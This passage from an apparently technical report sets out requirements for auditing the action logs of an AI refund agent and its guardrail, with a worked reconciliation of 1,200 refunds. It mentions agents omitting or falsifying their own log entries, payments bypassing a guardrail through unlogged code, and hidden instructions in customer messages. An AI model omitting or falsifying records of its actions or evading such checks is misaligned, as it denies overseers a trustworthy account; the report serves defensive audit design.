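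Suppose the auditor reads only records written by the agent and the team that runs it. Those records could be identical if the agent had taken one forbidden action and left it out, so a sound rule can never return "supported" for the claim. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries the team submitted. Likewise, if only the agent records approvals, the same log could exist even if nobody approved anything.

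Zhao's model makes four assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

- The audited team may omit actions but never invents them. METR, however, found falsified entries in about 7% of the surviving transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.
- Independent writers record accurately, and the audited team can't alter their records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a verification company's register of public web addresses. For 74 addresses, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signed hash of such a reading would be valid, but might cover only the start of the page.
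- An approval recorded for an account came from its owner. The intruders with Microsoft's stolen signing key could impersonate account owners.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind. Somebody has to establish this, usually with another record, whose completeness is then in question too.

The last problem has no purely logical solution. In practice, auditors can stop checking when they reach a control that makes a bypass difficult, such as a payment system that accepts requests only from the gateway, or a party with different interests, such as the bank.

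Self-written logs are still inadequate if agents can also invent entries and gateways can make mistakes, because even more histories then fit the same records. This also makes a verdict of "supported" harder to justify. "Contradicted" becomes less certain too, because it relies on the gateway having recorded a real action and on the server's log being complete. The proof is therefore more robust than the verdicts an auditor reaches with the method. Zhao hasn't tested whether auditors who use the method make fewer mistakes.

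### Did every large refund pass the guardrail?

The retailer can instead claim that, for every refund above 500 dollars paid on 1 December 2026, the guardrail returned "allow" under refund policy 31, for the same order and amount, before the payment. The payment ledger defines which refunds are in scope, and the finance department confirms that the ledger is complete by checking it against the bank's records. The guardrail team supplies the decision log, and the network team supplies the gateway log. The auditor applies Zhao's three verdicts.

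Suppose the ledger lists 1,200 such refunds, and 1,197 have a matching "allow" decision. The other three came from the 80 requests whose decision records were still missing after reconciliation. The remaining 77 requests led to smaller refunds or none, so they don't affect this claim.

| Refund | What the auditor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 540 dollars | Paid just before guardrail server 2 restarted, when 62 records disappeared | Undecidable: the log is incomplete for those seconds |
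| 710 dollars | An "allow" for the same order and amount, with a damaged request number | Undecidable, unless the decision rule accepts such matches |
| 880 dollars | No crash, no gap in the sequence numbers and no similar record | Undecidable, but urgent |

The log and the payment ledger are not enough to decide whether the claim is true. The 880-dollar refund is the most suspicious, but an unbroken sequence shows only that no numbered record is missing. The guardrail may have allowed the refund through code that never writes a record. The ledger lists payments but doesn't show whether the guardrail allowed them. IETF's *Decision Records* (2026), an individual draft, describes the general problem that most audit software writes a record when an action happens, so it can't represent the fact that nobody gave permission.

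A recorded "deny" for the 880-dollar refund, or proof that the payment bypassed the guardrail, would contradict the claim. Until such evidence appears, the auditor can report that at least 1,197 of the 1,200 refunds passed and at most three (0.25%) did not. The retailer should neither advertise the claim as true nor accuse anyone of bypassing the guardrail.

The missing records are still a finding, and Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the policy. If the retailer had claimed that "every guardrail decision has a record", the auditor could contradict it, because the 62 missing sequence numbers belong to decisions without records.

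Recording the guardrail's answer in one more field could settle all three cases. If the answers return through the gateway, the gateway can store each one next to its request. At one byte per answer, this adds a megabyte a day. The field would show whether the guardrail returned "allow", but not the policy version or the rule results.

### Ten requirements

The following list is based on the failures, tests and proposals described so far, and no standard contains it. Nian and colleagues also define auditability by measurable thresholds, such as the share of actions that have a record, but leave the numbers to each deployment. The numbers below are this report's choices for the refund agent, whose consequential actions are those that move money or change who receives it.

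| Requirement | Threshold | Evidence to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared scope | Every tool the agent can call is on the list of covered actions or has a stated reason for exclusion | The list and the agent's live permissions | The agent can call a tool that the list omits |
| 2. Stable identifiers | Every record matches exactly one request by identifier | All records from a day the auditor picks | Staff match records by amount and time |
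| 3. Stated durability | No acknowledged record of a consequential action disappears in a process crash, a power cut or the loss of one disk | Settings in the live database sessions; results of a test for each failure | The operator calls records "durable" without naming a failure |
| 4. Declared fail mode | Every type of action has a rule, and every action that ran without a normal record has a gap marker | The rules in force and the markers from the last outage | Payments went out during an outage, but there are no markers |
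| 5. Counted losses | An alert within five minutes, and a stored count, period and cause within a day | The list of losses and the history of server restarts | Servers crashed often, but the list is empty |
| 6. Deduplication | No record identifier appears twice in the final table | A count of distinct identifiers; a test that drops acknowledgements | Staff compare only totals |
| 7. Outside checkpoints | A checkpoint reaches an outside holder every minute | Copies obtained directly from the holder | The operator supplies both the log and the checkpoints |
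| 8. Second writer | Every consequential action is in both records, or someone explains the difference within five working days | Both exports, each from the team that keeps it | One administrator can change both records |
| 9. Tested recovery | 299 crashes at peak load without a lost record, and a detected loss on a weakened system | The test client's list and the log | The test has never detected a loss |
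| 10. Retention and controlled access | Records outlast the period for disputes, and the system logs every read of customers' text | Fifty of the oldest records; the access log | Nobody can check the old hashes |

A scope statement should cover every extract an auditor receives as well as the log as a whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record that supports a conclusion to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Without this information, the record supports conclusions only about the part observed. Exclusions can be easy to overlook. For example, the decision point that Shaw tested handles at most 64 requests at once in each worker process. It refuses further requests without recording them, so its log can't show how many customers it turned away during an overload.

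The five-minute alert is a choice too. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the control on logging failures from the US government's catalogue of security controls. One provision of the control calls for a real-time alert but lets each organisation set the period. At its peak, the refund agent makes 15,000 decisions in five minutes. Failed writes should trigger the alert, because a general health check can miss them. In Shaw's fault tests, the decision point kept answering health checks even while it was refusing most requests because it couldn't save their records. It missed health checks only in the runs where he killed it.

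Retention also depends on keeping whatever is needed to check old hashes. Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, hashes sensitive values in its audit log with a secret random value called a salt. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, once an operator disables an audit device (a destination for the log), nobody can hash a value to compare it with the old entries. Enabling the device again at the same path doesn't help, because Vault creates a new salt. An auditor should therefore try to verify some of the oldest records, not just confirm that the files exist.

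### Three levels

Not every action needs a record that meets all ten requirements in full. How strictly the requirements should apply depends on the consequences if nobody could establish what happened, and on whom the record's reader has to trust.

| Requirement | Routine monitoring | Internal review | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Required | Required | Required |
| Stable identifiers | Optional | Required | Required |
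| Stated durability | Any, if stated | Process crash and power cut | Also the loss of one disk |
| Declared fail mode | Required | Required | Required |
| Counted losses | Required | Required | Required |
| Deduplication | Optional | Required | Required |
| Outside checkpoints | Not needed | Daily, held by another team | Every minute, held by another organisation |
| Second writer | Not needed | Another team | Another team, confirmed against an outside party's records |
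| Tested recovery | Daily test request | 59 crashes without a loss | 299 crashes without a loss |
| Retention and controlled access | A few weeks | Until disputes expire | The same, and the auditor can suspend deletion |

Engineers doing routine monitoring need averages, so they can tolerate missing records if they know when and where the losses occurred. An internal reviewer asks about individual cases, so each one needs a record. The reviewer trusts the organisation but may suspect a particular employee or team, so another team should hold the checkpoints and the second record. An independent auditor can't assume that the organisation itself is honest. The crash tests also become stricter. By the earlier calculation, 59 crashes without a loss put an upper limit of about 5% on the share of crashes that lose a record, and 299 lower it to 1%.

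There is a precedent for setting levels by risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest attacker it can withstand:

- 0: the agent's own account
- 1: logs that the agent can't edit but the provider can
- 2: signed records with checkpoints that outsiders have witnessed
- 3: records made inside protected hardware that proves which program was running

They provisionally suggest a minimum of grade 1 for low-risk systems, 2 for high-risk systems and 3 for safety-critical ones. The weakest record on which a conclusion depends sets the grade for all the evidence. The same rule makes sense here, so a log reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. For example, a log without a required second writer fails the level even if it has strong results on nine other requirements.

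The refund guardrail belongs at the independent audit level. Its daily budget of 2,000,000 dollars allows up to 730 million dollars of refunds a year, employees could profit from false approvals, and a customer in a dispute has no reason to trust the retailer's own log. Order lookups can stay at the routine level. The guardrail doesn't yet qualify for independent audit, judging by the evidence of 1 December. A crash destroyed the records of refunds that customers had already received, and 11 requests had no exact match because of damaged request numbers.

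### Cost, privacy, availability and paper compliance

Staff time is a stronger objection to these requirements than computing time. Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record, which is small beside a model call. But apart from the crash, the reconciliation for 1 December left 27 discrepancies, which would take almost seven hours to examine at 15 minutes each. The retailer can examine large refunds first, check a random sample of the small ones and fix recurring causes such as the damaged request numbers. It can also put low-risk actions at a lower level, provided the scope statement makes this clear.

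The designs described earlier improve the evidence while limiting the surveillance that customers may object to. They keep conversations out of the second record and let the retailer delete them without breaking the log. But privacy limits what an auditor can decide. Once the retailer deletes conversations after a year, nobody can check whether a hidden instruction in a customer's message influenced an older refund. The retailer should list the claims it needs to defend, keep only the fields those claims require, and settle any claim that depends on a conversation's text before deleting that text.

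The objection about availability is the most serious, because a strict log can stop the service. Vault refuses requests when no enabled audit device can record them, and HashiCorp warns that ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack". A second device helps if the first returns an error, but not necessarily if it hangs. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains that requests don't complete while an enabled device is blocked, for example by a network outage. The refund agent therefore needs both the client deadline described earlier and a backup place to write. A backup also matters under the US control catalogue, whose provision for shutting down all or part of a system after a logging failure doesn't apply if there is another way to log. The retailer must declare a fail mode, but it can choose to fail open where stopping would do more harm.

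An organisation could produce documents for all ten requirements and still have a poor log, even if it complies with Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim. The auditor can make it harder to pass on documents alone by choosing the day to reconcile, collecting each export from the team that keeps it, and submitting an unannounced test refund of 501 dollars. A buyer who hears that a vendor's logs are "tamper-proof" can ask which record the agent doesn't write.

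None of these checks establishes that the refund policy is fair or that the guardrail's rules are sensible. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly warn that a badly designed audit can get a high grade under their system when its evidence is well attested but irrelevant.
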